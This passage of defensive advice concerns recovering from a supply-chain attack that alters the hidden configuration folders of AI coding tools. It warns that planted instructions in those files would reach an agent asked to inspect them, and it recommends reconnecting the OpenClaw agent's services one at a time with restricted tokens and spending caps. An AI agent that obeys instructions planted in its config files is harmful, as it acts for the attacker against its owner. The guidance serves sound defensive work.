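- Check downloaded projects for the hidden folders of every coding tool, including tools the owner doesn't use. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* found that a related toolkit alters the files of 13 of them.

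The owner should read these files in a plain text viewer. Opening a project in a coding tool may run its start-up commands, and asking the agent to check its own files would give it the instructions the owner is looking for.

The owner can then start OpenClaw with no services connected and add them one at a time. The mail token should again not have permission to send mail, and the code host can stay disconnected. The new model key needs a spending cap from the first day, with auto-reload switched off.
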